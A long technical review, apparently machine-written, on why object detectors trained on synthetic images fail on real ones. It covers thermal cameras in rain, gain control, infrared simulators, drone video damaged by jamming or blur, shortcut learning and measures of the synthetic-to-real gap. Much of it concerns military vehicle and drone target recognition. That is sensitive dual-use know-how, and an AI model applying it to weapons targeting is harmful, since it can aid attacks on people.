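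Finally, rainy weather changes what surfaces reflect. Suppose two surfaces at 17 °C face the sky, one painted (ε = 0.95) and one of weathered metal (ε = 0.6). Under a clear sky with an effective temperature of −23 °C, Planck's law at 10.5 micrometres gives apparent temperatures of about 15 °C and 3 °C. Under low rain clouds at 12 °C, they appear to be at about 17 °C and 15 °C. In this example, the clouds reduce the contrast from 12 K to less than 2 K, although neither surface has changed temperature. A film of water also changes the emissivity, and standing water can reflect a warm object. *The MONET dataset* (2023), a collection of thermal drone images, mentions ghost effects from surface reflections, but measurements of how rain alters them appear to be missing as well.

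### Detector accuracy in rain

Krišto and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a thermal detector in rain. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on 4,270 images of people in clear weather, fog and heavy rain and tested it on 1,841 others. Average precision was 98.08 percent in rain and 97.85 percent in both clear weather and fog. Before its first false alarm, the detector found 75 percent of the people in rain, 50 percent in fog and 35 percent in clear weather. People were therefore at least as easy to find in rain as in the other conditions, which fits the larger thermal contrast.

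A second model, trained only on clear-weather images, scored almost 100 percent in clear weather and rain, but 79.39 percent on the full test set. Fog accounted for nearly all of the loss. People more than 50 metres away did not show up in the foggy recordings. So for people on winter nights, training without images of rain did little harm.

The test leaves the question open for vehicles, because an unheated truck, unlike a person, is not much warmer than a field at 2 °C. All the images came from one camera and a handful of recording sessions, so many training and test frames probably resemble each other closely. When the researchers tried a version of the model on other public thermal datasets, mean average precision ranged from 97 percent, where people's silhouettes resembled those in the training images, to about 35 percent on two datasets with very different camera positions and distances,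 a far larger drop than the rain caused.

### Noise, calibration and automatic gain control

The noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD) is the temperature difference that produces a signal as large as the camera's random noise. A lower value is better, and good uncooled sensors reach about 0.05 K. Because this noise arises in the camera, it does not shrink when rain weakens the signal. Jobert and colleagues express this effect as a contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the temperature contrast times the responsivity, divided by the noise. A drop that lowers responsivity to 90 percent also lowers this ratio by a tenth.

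NETD normally covers only noise that changes from frame to frame. Microbolometers also have fixed-pattern noise, because no two pixels respond in quite the same way. Non-uniformity correction compensates for these differences. Suppose the camera views a uniform plate at 20 °C and then at 40 °C. Pixel A reads 1,000 and 2,000, and pixel B reads 1,100 and 2,300. A gains 50 units per degree and B gains 60, so the camera can convert a reading of 1,500 from A and 1,700 from B to the same temperature, 30 °C.

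The calibration drifts as the camera warms or cools. Many cameras briefly close a shutter and recalibrate each pixel against it, while others estimate the correction in software. Between corrections, some of the pattern returns as faint grain or stripes that stay still while the scene moves. Averaging several frames reduces random noise but does not remove this pattern. Cold rain on the housing could plausibly speed up the drift.

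Thermal sensors typically record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, which is thousands of possible values, but most detectors take 8-bit images with 256 grey levels. Automatic gain control (AGC) makes the conversion. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes a simple form of it:

output = (I + r − min) / (max − min)

I is the pixel's ideal reading, r is its leftover fixed-pattern error, and min and max are the lowest and highest readings in the frame. The output runs from 0 to 1, and the camera spreads it over the grey levels. Since min and max depend on the whole scene, an object at constant temperature can change brightness between frames when something else enters the scene.

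The following example, with invented values, combines AGC with the effects of rain. The camera has an NETD of 0.05 K. In the wet scene, temperature differences are smaller across the whole frame, including between the vehicle and the ground. Transmission stays at 0.6 to keep the comparison simple.

| | Dry scene | Wet scene |
|---|---|---|
| True difference, vehicle to ground | 5 K | 1 K |
| Apparent difference (× 0.6) | 3 K | 0.6 K |
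| Range of apparent temperatures in the scene | 20 K | 3 K |
| Grey levels per kelvin (256 / range) | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| Contrast in the 8-bit image | 38 levels | 51 levels |
| Noise in the 8-bit image | 0.6 levels | 4.3 levels |
| Contrast divided by noise | 60 | 12 |

The vehicle has more contrast in the wet image than in the dry one, although its temperature difference from the background is only a fifth as large. AGC has masked this loss and amplified the noise almost sevenfold. A developer who checked only the vehicle's contrast would think that rain had improved the image. A drop on the window has a similar effect. If it weakens all the differences in the scene by a tenth, AGC stretches them back to the same grey levels and amplifies the noise by a further 11 percent.

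A contrast-to-noise ratio of 12 is still more than enough to detect a vehicle that covers many pixels. At longer range that margin disappears, because transmission falls and the vehicle shrinks to a few pixels. Strong noise can greatly reduce the accuracy of detection models on infrared images. In one test in *WiSE-OD* (2025), which adds artificial defects to infrared images, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 77.6 percent on clean images to 28.1 percent with Gaussian noise and to 52.5 percent with defocus blur. This artificial noise may be stronger than anything that rain and AGC produce together.

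AGC can also erase an object. If a fire in the wet scene widens the range to 200 K, each kelvin gets 1.28 grey levels, and the vehicle's 0.6 K contrast covers less than one grey level. Some cameras limit this problem by ignoring extreme values or adjusting contrast separately in different parts of the image.

These choices are a major reason the same object looks different on two cameras. A camera that maps a fixed 20 K range to the display would show the vehicle in the wet scene with about 8 levels of contrast instead of 51. Lenses, noise and calibration also differ, and some displays show hot objects as white while others show them as black. Krišto and colleagues therefore added grey copies of their training images in both polarities.

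The conversion visibly changes the image even when the sensor data are identical. *Joint tone mapping and denoising of thermal infrared images via multi-scale Retinex* (2023) compared several conversions of the same 16-bit images. Methods based on Retinex, which adjusts brightness relative to the surrounding area, gave sharper but noisier images than the camera maker's conversion. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) trains a network to choose the conversion that suits the task, such as object detection. This requires the camera's raw values, which many video feeds no longer contain.

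### Physics-based simulators

A physics-based infrared simulator calculates temperatures first and the picture afterwards. It divides a 3D model into small patches and keeps a heat account for each:

change in stored heat = absorbed sunlight + absorbed infrared − emitted infrared + heat from the air + heat from neighbouring patches + heat from engines and electronics

Any of the exchange terms can be negative. Temperature depends on past conditions as well as present ones, so the program simulates hours of weather and vehicle use before it renders an image. It then applies the imaging equation to each patch, including reflections from the sky and nearby objects. *VisionSIM* (2026), a research simulator for robots, follows this sequence and also models the microbolometer's slow response, which smears moving objects.

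Many simulators use an atmospheric model such as MODTRAN to represent the air. *Set-Based Transformer for Atmospheric Compensation in Standoff LWIR Hyperspectral Imaging* (2026) used it to calculate transmission and path radiance along lines of sight, drawing on a database of 82,828 atmospheric profiles. The profiles describe temperature, pressure, humidity and ozone under clear skies, so a developer would have to model rain separately.

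MuSES, a commercial program from the US company ThermoAnalytics, is the best-known military example. According to the company's *MuSES-based Synthetic Imagery for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, MuSES calculates heat flow, emission, reflections, atmospheric loss and path radiance, and can add sensor blur and noise. A companion program, CoTherm, automatically varies the weather, viewpoint and other settings. The company's description does not list fixed-pattern noise, non-uniformity correction or AGC, and gives no detail on wet surfaces or water on the window.

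In *Training Automated Target Recognition Systems with Physics-Based Signature Data*, the company says that the US Army regards MuSES as its primary tool for predicting the thermal appearance of vehicles and that CoTherm can generate millions of labelled images. It also rates both programs at technology readiness level 9, the highest of nine levels of maturity. Even if these claims are accurate, they do not show that detectors trained on the software's images work on real cameras. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes MuSES in nearly the same words as the company, so it offers little independent support.

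Work by the US Army and its partners confirms that people outside the company use such tools. *Visible and thermal spectrum synthetic image generation with DIRSIG and MuSES* (May, Maurer and Sanders, 2017) describes generating images for a course that teaches soldiers to recognise vehicles. DIRSIG simulates scenes and can place vehicles with temperatures from MuSES into a wider landscape. However, the images were made for human trainees, who can probably overlook small errors in noise or grey level that a neural network would pick up.

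In *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition* (2023), Perez, Vanstone and colleagues at the US Army's aviation and missile centre and Lockheed Martin trained networks on synthetic infrared images and tested them on real ones from a military database. They chose target and background models to suit the general thermal conditions of the real recordings, and derived their sensor model from measurements. The sensor model accounts for the camera's effect on the image, which a temperature calculation leaves out. But matching the conditions of the test recordings makes the test easier than deployment in unfamiliar weather.

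### Recoloured and generated images

The easier alternative is to recolour a visible image, either with a fixed rule or with a network that translates photographs into infrared-like pictures. A visible image records reflected light, not temperature, so a recently used truck and a cold one can look identical, as can dry metal surfaces with different emissivities. A translation network can only estimate these differences from what was typical in its training data.

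In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce infrared-like backgrounds from captions of web photographs, then added glowing drones in Blender. The strength of the glow was random, but the software raised it against dark backgrounds to keep enough contrast. This makes the drones easy to learn from but leaves out some of the faint targets that poor weather produces. The team then blurred some images and added Gaussian and Poisson noise. Poisson noise suits sensors that count photons but is a poor match for a microbolometer, whose plates respond to heating.

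Liiv and colleagues state plainly that their pipeline is not a full radiometric simulator, and their detectors worked poorly on real thermal images until they added real training data. The two approaches differ as follows:

| | Physics-based simulation | Recoloured or generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | Calculated from weather, materials and heat sources | Guessed from appearance, or random |
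| Reflections and emissivity | Calculated, if material data are good | Imitated at best |
| Loss and emission in the air | Calculated, usually for clear or hazy air | Imitated with generic fog, if at all |
| Noise in kelvin | Possible, from the camera's NETD | Not possible, because grey levels have no temperature scale |
| Fixed pattern and AGC | Possible as an added step | Only as an effect on finished grey levels |
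| Effort per new vehicle | High: geometry, materials and heat sources | Low |

The noise and AGC rows matter most for the wet scene in the worked example. With simulated radiances, a developer can lower the contrast, add 0.05 K of noise and some residual fixed-pattern noise, and then run the target camera's AGC, which amplifies the noise as it would in the real camera. A recoloured image has lost the temperature scale, and stretching its contrast amplifies the grain of the original photograph instead.

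## Jamming: camera motion and damaged video

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of radio signals that drown out the ones a receiver needs. It affects a camera's images only indirectly, in two ways, because it does not change the light or heat that enters the lens. First, an aircraft that loses satellite navigation (GNSS) or its control link may drift, correct abruptly or change flight mode, which moves its camera. Second, interference on the video link damages the picture after the camera has recorded it. Analogue video picks up static, while digital video loses blocks, freezes and lags.

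### From lost navigation to a moving camera

To hover in place, a drone compares its GNSS position with the intended one and tilts against the wind to correct any difference. Without GNSS, the flight controller can estimate its position from inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, but small errors build up quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the estimate by 5 metres after 10 seconds and by 45 metres after 30. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) describes a controller that switched to level flight after about 30 seconds of growing error.

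Losing the control link can also move the camera. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), on tests of small drones, lists landing and returning home among the possible reactions to radio interference. A drone returning home usually turns first, which swings the camera away from whatever it was filming.

Summaries of two investigations by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch show how a navigation fault can affect a drone's flight, though neither mentions jamming. In 2019, a GPS-compass error switched a survey drone from automated flight to a mode that required manual control. The drone drifted with the wind beyond a line of trees and hit the roof of a house. In a 2025 case, one drone in a swarm of 540 left its planned path and climbed to 196 metres because vibration had corrupted its position and altitude estimates.

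There is little evidence that jamming itself shakes the camera. There appear to be no published measurements of camera rotation or image blur before and during jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian drone maker who said that drones with on-board image recognition had problems following moving targets, but the comment doesn't show whether camera motion or weak software was the cause. A drone could also lose GNSS, drift smoothly and keep sending sharp video.

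### Motion blur, rolling shutter and stabilizers

How much the image degrades depends mostly on how fast the camera turns. For example, a camera with 640 pixels across a 60-degree view has about 10.7 pixels per degree. If it turns at 100 degrees per second, the scene moves across the sensor at about 1,070 pixels per second. Each pixel collects light throughout the exposure, so a 10-millisecond exposure smears every point over about 11 pixels.

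A vehicle 20 pixels wide then becomes a smear about 31 pixels wide. Only the middle 9 pixels keep their full contrast, and the edges fade out over 11 pixels on each side. Narrow details lose more contrast, with a bright stripe 3 pixels wide keeping only about 28 percent. That loss could easily hide the features that distinguish one truck from another.

Drifting has much less effect. A drone that slides sideways at 10 metres per second while filming a vehicle 100 metres away changes its line of sight by about 6 degrees per second, which smears the vehicle by 0.6 pixels. In bright sun the exposure might last 1 millisecond, so even the fast turn would smear the image by only about one pixel. At dusk the camera needs a longer exposure to keep sensor noise down, so the same turn smears the image more. Uncooled thermal cameras cannot avoid this blur with a shorter exposure, because their heat-sensitive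 plates respond slowly.

Most cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If this readout takes 20 milliseconds, the scene moves about 21 pixels between the top row and the bottom row, so upright lines lean. This shift is slightly more than the width of the vehicle, but the vehicle itself hardly changes shape. If it is 10 pixels high in a frame of 480 rows, the camera reads it in 0.4 milliseconds and it leans by less than half a pixel. Its position shifts by up to 21 pixels, depending on its row, which matters more for tracking the vehicle between frames or calculating its position on the ground than for recognising it. Vibration at 100 cycles per second shakes the camera back and forth twice during the readout, which bends straight lines into waves.

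A gimbal, a motorized mount that turns the camera against the aircraft's rotation, can prevent much of this blur. If it cancels 90 percent of the rotation in the example, the blur shrinks to about one pixel. But its motors have limited speed and range, and they cannot cancel sideways movement. Many small first-person-view (FPV) drones have no gimbal. Electronic stabilization shifts and crops frames after the camera records them, which steadies the video but leaves the blur in each frame.

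### Damage on the video link

Many small FPV drones still transmit analogue video because it is cheap and light and adds little delay, according to *AnalogDepth* (Amorim and Proença, 2026). To isolate the transmission noise, the researchers clamped a drone with its camera facing a plain surface and subtracted the median image from each frame. The remaining noise was mostly horizontal bands and flicker in the brightness of the whole frame. Its spectral flatness was 0.218, compared with 1 for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The researchers varied the lighting and put metal objects between transmitter and receiver, but did not test jamming, which may produce other patterns.

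Digital video fails differently because of how it is compressed. *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022) explains that the common H.264 format stores a few complete images, called keyframes, and describes the other frames by their differences from earlier ones. If the link loses part of a keyframe, the decoder applies the later differences to a damaged image, and smears and blocks spread from frame to frame. With a keyframe every two seconds and 30 frames per second, one loss could affect up to 60 frames. In the paper's simulations, packet loss mainly caused this visible damage, while low bandwidth mainly caused missing frames.

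Delayed video can cause location errors even when the picture is undamaged. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second is already 5 metres from where the detector on the ground places it.

Motion blur and rolling-shutter distortion affect detectors both on the drone and on the ground, but an onboard detector that takes its images directly from the camera avoids damage from the video link. Ukraine uses both arrangements. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small models that run on cheap chips aboard the drone. On the ground, according to the Institute for the Study of War, the Vezha system collects streamed battlefield video and uses an AI model called Avengers to find objects in it.

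Images can also be damaged between the camera and an on-board computer. In *MonoRace* (2026), a study of drone racing, electrical interference in long camera cables corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on each of ten flights. The interference occurred because the cables bent under high thrust and touched other components. A developer who finds damaged frames should therefore check the wiring before concluding that a jammer caused them.

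### Why simulated training images lack these effects

Most synthetic training sets consist of separate still images. The renderer computes each image for a single instant, so it has no motion blur or rolling-shutter distortion. The program sets the camera's exact position, as in the TNO vehicle set, so neither wind nor a flight controller disturbs it. Because the images are not consecutive video frames, they also lack the damage caused by video compression and interrupted radio links.

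Simulating the motion in full takes a lot of computing. *Let's Roll* (Hu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) rendered city streets in Unreal Engine 5 at 32,400 frames per second and built each rolling-shutter image from 1,080 frames, taking each row from a different frame.

Blur is easier to imitate because a program can convolve a sharp image with a blur kernel, a small map of the path that a point of light traces during the exposure. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, generated 180,000 kernels from a random model of camera movement with adjustable shake and exposure. Each kernel blurs the whole image in the same way. This is a fair approximation for small rotations, but when a camera moves sideways, nearby objects should blur more than distant ones.

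The boxes need correcting too. If the smear runs to one side of the object's original position, the box is no longer centred on the object. In tests with the most severe blur, leaving this error in the training data lowered mAP@50 by up to 8 to 10 percentage points. Even when the smear is centred, the right box is ambiguous. In the example above, a box around the 31-pixel smear and a box of the vehicle's true 20-pixel width have an IoU of 0.65, assuming equal heights. If the true width is used as the label, a detection that covers the whole smear would count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

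Developers can reproduce the video link by sending rendered video through a real encoder and an emulated network. They can also add a flight controller and wind to the simulator to reproduce the flight, preferably fitting them to recorded errors. Both methods would still need realistic jamming settings, which are hard to choose without published measurements.

### Measured effects of motion

Sayed and Brostow measured how much accuracy a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, loses on blurry images from three public datasets: RealBlur, which contains real blur, and GoPro and REDS, whose blur is synthesized from video. The table gives mAP@50 for the original detector, the same detector run on images deblurred by software, and a set of detectors trained on different kinds of blur, with a small network that chooses between them.

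| Dataset | Original, sharp images | Original, blurry images | Deblurred first | Trained on blur, blurry images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealBlur | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GoPro | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| REDS | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Blur lowered the original detector's score by between a third and almost half, and training on artificial blur recovered roughly half of the loss. The datasets had no bounding boxes, so the researchers used another detector's output on the sharp images as the ground truth. The absolute scores are therefore less reliable than the differences between them.

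Deblurring helped on only one of the three datasets, but newer methods may do better. Hu, Huang and Ishikawa (2026) report in *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* that their deblurring method significantly improved detection on real drone video. Running such a method on board would take extra computing power and time.

Rolling shutter seems to matter less. In *Let's Roll*, the detector YOLOv8 found pedestrians equally well with either type of shutter at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (0.82 for both), but mAP@50:95 fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with the rolling shutter. The shutter may not explain all of that fall, because people labelled the rolling-shutter images while the software labelled the others, and the average box sizes differed considerably. The fall was also slightly smaller for pedestrians moving ten times as fast (0.72 to 0.59), although faster movement should cause more distortion.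 The cameras stood still, so the experiment provides little evidence about a turning drone.

Tracking software follows one object through a video. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 trackers on drone videos with artificial damage. Motion blur lowered their success score, which measures how well the predicted and true boxes overlap, by 18.2 percent on average. Precision, which in tracking measures the distance between the box centres, fell by only 9.2 percent. The trackers often stayed near the object but misjudged its extent, which fits the ambiguity in the boxes.

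### Measured effects of compression and lost data

Detectors tolerate moderate compression. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues, 2022) tested YOLOv5 on 50 surveillance videos compressed to five quality levels. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.89 when the average data rate fell from 2.32 to 0.34 megabits per second, then dropped to 0.84 at 0.19 and to 0.76 at 0.12. Detection worsened most for small and fast-moving objects, which are common in drone video. For compressed still images from drones, *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) found losses in mean average precision (mAP) of about 2.7 percent at a quality setting of 90 and 5.3 percent at 70.

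Lost data does more harm. Chang and Fu streamed videos over emulated networks, and tracking accuracy dropped once the link lost more than one packet in a thousand. Training on artificially altered images did not restore performance in their tests. They also found that trackers could score better when the end of a video was missing, because they had less time to lose the object. A test that scores only the frames that arrive can therefore miss the harm done by a bad link.

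*SkyHaul* (2020) comes closest to measuring a ground-side detector on damaged drone video. The researchers streamed video from drones to a detector on a server and compared its output with results from the undamaged on-board recording. Accuracy relative to that recording was 97 percent over their own relay network, but as low as 10 percent over a comparison network that lost frame data. The 10 percent figure came from a stream of 440 megabits per second, far more than ordinary drone video needs, and the loss was caused by limited network capacity, not jamming.

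The best evidence on analogue video comes from Amorim and Proença, who trained a distance-estimating model on clean synthetic images with different kinds of added noise and tested it on six indoor FPV flights. The model's average error across the flights was 0.405 both before this training and after training with Gaussian noise. Training with recorded noise lowered the error to 0.305, and training with artificial noise that had the same average spectrum lowered it to 0.363. Adding Gaussian noise, the usual way to add grain to training images, may therefore not help with analogue video, although nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with an object detector.

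A ground-side model may have to deal with blur and noise at once, and together they can do more damage than their separate effects suggest. In tests by Liu and colleagues, defocus blur lowered tracking success by 13.8 percent and Gaussian noise lowered it by 20.3 percent. If these losses compounded, the two together would lower it by 31 percent, but the measured loss was 36.3 percent. The damage in those tests affected every frame, whereas interference on a real link may come and go, giving a tracker some clean frames in which to find the object again.

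## How image differences become detection errors, and how the gap is measured

A difference between simulated and real images matters only if it changes the detector's output. In the winter tests by Krišto and colleagues, for example, a model trained without any images of rain still found nearly everyone in rain. Other omissions cause large losses in detection. The effect depends largely on which features the detector uses to recognise an object, and synthetic training images can lead it to use the wrong ones.

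### Shortcut learning

Training reduces a detector's error on the training images using any patterns that help, including ones unrelated to the object. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Simulated vehicles may have cleaner edges and more uniform surfaces than anything around them, or the renderer may leave a faint trace along their outlines. A detector that responds to a crisp outline around a smooth patch would find almost every vehicle in the simulator. It would also score well on synthetic test images, so developers might not notice the problem until they tested the detector on real ones.

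Liiv and colleagues made synthetic thermal images of drones and measured how much the strength of brightness changes varied inside each drone's bounding box. This variance was over four times higher for real drones, which heat unevenly and whose images contain camera noise, than for the synthetic ones, which were close to uniform silhouettes. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, synthetic images also tend to vary less in fine texture, a mismatch that a method called PASTA tries to correct.

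These differences make shortcuts possible, but they do not prove that a detector uses them. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest shortcut learning as a possible reason that adding a few real images often helps so much. They also mention errors in modelling the sensor or scene, and cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers.

A more direct test is to put the suspected cue where there is no vehicle. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) used this test to check whether vehicle detectors trained on simulated radar images had learned to find traces of pasting. The researchers pasted a simulated house and tree into real radar backgrounds, and also tested patchworks of real images, which contain seams but no simulated vehicles. They concluded that the detectors were not exploiting the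 traces. The detectors' accuracy on real measurements was almost 90 percent.

### From one image to a missed truck, a false alarm and a misplaced box

Suppose a detector trained on clean renders receives a real frame of a truck in glare. The first layers apply small filters that respond to local patterns such as edges and spots. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as wheels below a flat side. The last layers compute a score for every class and four numbers that set a box's position and size, at each of many positions in the frame. The software then discards boxes whose scores fall below the confidence threshold. Glare and noise change the responses of the first filters, which changes the input to every later layer.

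A toy model with invented weights shows what can follow. It has three features, each between 0 and 1 in the training images: a sharp outline, a smooth surface and visible wheels. The confidence that a patch contains a truck is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = 3 × outline + 2 × smoothness + 1 × wheels − 3

The large weights on outline and smoothness are the shortcut. Applied to four patches, the formula gives:

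| Patch | Outline | Smoothness | Wheels | z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic truck | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Real truck in glare | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Shipping container | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Metal roof, contrast stretched | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the real truck, although its wheels are clearly visible, and reports the container and the roof as trucks.

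Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images because the formula doesn't measure whether a patch resembles the training data. The roof's outline is stronger than any in training, perhaps because automatic gain control has stretched the contrast, so it scores higher than a synthetic truck. A real network has millions of weights instead of three, but its final scores have the same weakness. They compare the evidence for the classes it was trained on, so an unknown type of vehicle can receive a high score for the known class it most resembles.

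The detector can also find the truck but misplace the box. Suppose the truck is 50 pixels wide and 25 high, and tall grass blurs the lower 9 rows. A detector trained on complete, crisp outlines might box only the upper 16 rows. The IoU is then 16/25 = 0.64, which fails the thresholds of 0.65 and above in mAP@50:95. The confidence score may hardly change, because in many detectors it mostly reflects the class rather than the fit of the box.

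Drone results from Liiv and colleagues suggest that misplaced boxes are a large part of the gap. They trained four sizes of RF-DETR, a recent detector, on either 20,000 synthetic images or 100 real ones. On real test images, the models trained on synthetic data scored 8 to 11 percent lower in mAP@50 than those trained on real data, and 29 to 34 percent lower in mAP@50:95. The models trained on synthetic data found most of the drones but placed the boxes less accurately. Some of this inaccuracy may come from labelling conventions, because a renderer's box reaches the exact tips of the rotors, while a person may draw a looser or tighter box around a blurry drone.

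### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a proof that limits how much worse a model can do on a new kind of data. Applied to simulation, it reads:

real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ d + λ

The proof covers models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a vehicle. Developers can easily measure the synthetic error, which is the share of simulated images the model gets wrong.

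The divergence, d, measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between synthetic and real images. The two models must come from the same family, such as versions of one network with different weights. Half of d is the largest such difference for any pair in the family. A model that recognises trucks by their outlines and one that recognises them by their wheels might agree on every synthetic image but disagree on 60 percent of real ones. Half of d would then be at least 0.6, and the developer could not tell from a low synthetic error which of the two models they had.

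The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of synthetic and real error that a single model can achieve. It is small if the same features identify vehicles in both kinds of data, but large if the labels conflict, as with the recovery vehicles that a simulator labels as tanks, or if the real sensor loses the detail needed to tell vehicles apart.

The bound gives no usable number for a deployed detector. To estimate d, researchers often train a classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones. If its error rate is e, half of d is roughly 1 − 2e. Modern networks are good at this task, and an error rate of 1 percent makes half of d about 0.98. Adding a synthetic error of 0.02 brings the limit to 1.00 even before λ is added, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Calculating λ requires labelled real images, which a developer could use to measure the real error directly.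 The bound also does not cover box placement or mAP, and it applies only to the real conditions that the samples represent.

But it does explain why making the two kinds of images look alike isn't always enough. Blurring every image until nobody could tell synthetic from real would reduce d, but it would also erase much of the difference between a tank and a truck, which would increase λ.

### Measuring the gap

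Researchers can measure the gap directly by training one detector on synthetic images and another on real ones, then testing both on the same labelled real images. This takes hours of training and requires labelled real data, so researchers have looked for scores they can compute from the images alone.

The simplest scores compare pixel statistics such as brightness, contrast and texture. One is the earth mover's distance between two brightness histograms, which is the average number of grey levels pixels would have to shift to turn one histogram into the other. Liiv and colleagues also measured the roughness of the histograms. Automatic gain control leaves comb-like gaps in a histogram, which the synthetic images lacked. Median roughness was 0.31 in the real test images and 0.10 in the synthetic ones. But it was only 0.13 in the team's real training images, which came mostly from other datasets.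 So a large difference in roughness may be due to the camera as much as to simulation.

The Fréchet distance compares features instead of pixels. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the measure fits a bell curve to the features of each set. With a single feature, the formula is

squared distance = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the synthetic images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. With many features, the formula becomes

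squared distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ is now a list of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Papers usually report this squared value. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), takes its features from Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs.

The Fréchet distance compares only the means and spread of image features. Suppose that in real images a feature is −1 for vehicles with cold engines and +1 for vehicles with hot ones, and that the two are equally common. In synthetic images, the same feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance is zero, even though most of the synthetic vehicles have lukewarm engines and no real ones do. Liiv and colleagues add that the result depends on the number of images.

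Kernel distances avoid the bell-curve assumption. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two images' features, and the distance is

average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the synthetic set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

With invented averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the distance is 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.5. It would be about zero if the sets came from the same distribution. Liiv and colleagues used features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and averaged the distance over 500 random draws of 50 images.

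The Vendi score measures the diversity of one set of images, without comparing it to another, by estimating how many effectively different images it contains. The calculation divides a table of similarities between all pairs of images by the number of images, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. Four identical images score 1 and four completely dissimilar ones score 4. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. Images with a high score are varied, but may not vary in the same ways as real camera images. The synthetic drone images scored 135 and the real test images 40, mainly because the synthetic backgrounds were much more varied and detailed than real thermal ones. For the drones alone, the scores were almost equal, at 22.5 and 23.7.

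### Whether the measures predict accuracy

Liiv and colleagues calculated these measures for several training sets and reported how well detectors trained on each set performed. The table below shows three of the sets, with accuracy for the largest RF-DETR model. Distances are measured from each training set to the real test images, and the kernel distances are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training set | Earth mover's distance | Kernel distance, full images | Kernel distance, objects only | mAP@50 | mAP@50:95 |
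|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic drones | 29.9 | 332 | 160 | 0.880 | 0.463 |
| Synthetic drones and real colour photographs of birds | 52.8 | 368 | 302 | 0.839 | 0.522 |
| 100 real thermal images | 18.8 | 223 | 85 | 0.972 | 0.698 |

The real training set is the closest by every measure and gives the best detector. However, adding the bird photographs increased all three distances and still raised mAP@50:95 for all nine models that the team tested. In contrast, mAP@50 fell for all four sizes of RF-DETR. Whether distance predicted the change therefore depends on the accuracy measure. The researchers had too few training sets for a proper correlation analysis, and they treat the distance measures as diagnostic aids.

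The full-image distance between the 100 real training images and the real test images is also large, at two thirds of the distance between the synthetic images and the same test images. A single distance between synthetic and real data therefore includes both the effect of simulation and ordinary differences between cameras and places.

Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025), in *SDQM*, ran a larger test. Their team includes a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They drew hundreds of subsets from three collections with both synthetic and real images, showing aircraft from above, vehicles from above and industrial metal parts. They trained a small detector, YOLO11n, for ten passes through each subset and measured its mAP@50 on real images, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. Then they checked how strongly each score correlated with that result, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no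 relation:

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|
| α-precision | How much of the synthetic data looks like typical real data | 0.45 |
| β-recall | How much of the variety in the real data the synthetic data cover | 0.59 |
| Authenticity | How few synthetic images nearly copy real ones | −0.35 |
| MAUVE | Overall similarity of the two distributions | 0.57 |
| SDQM | Combination of several measures | 0.87 |

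β-recall, the best single score in the table, accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy (0.59² = 0.35). The comparison did not include the Fréchet distance. The scores also depend on the network that supplies the features. For the aircraft images, β-recall was 0.19 with one network and zero with two others. For the overhead vehicle images, MAUVE (higher means more similar) was 0.008 between two sets of real images and 0.004 between real and synthetic ones, so here too most of the measured difference has little to do with simulation.

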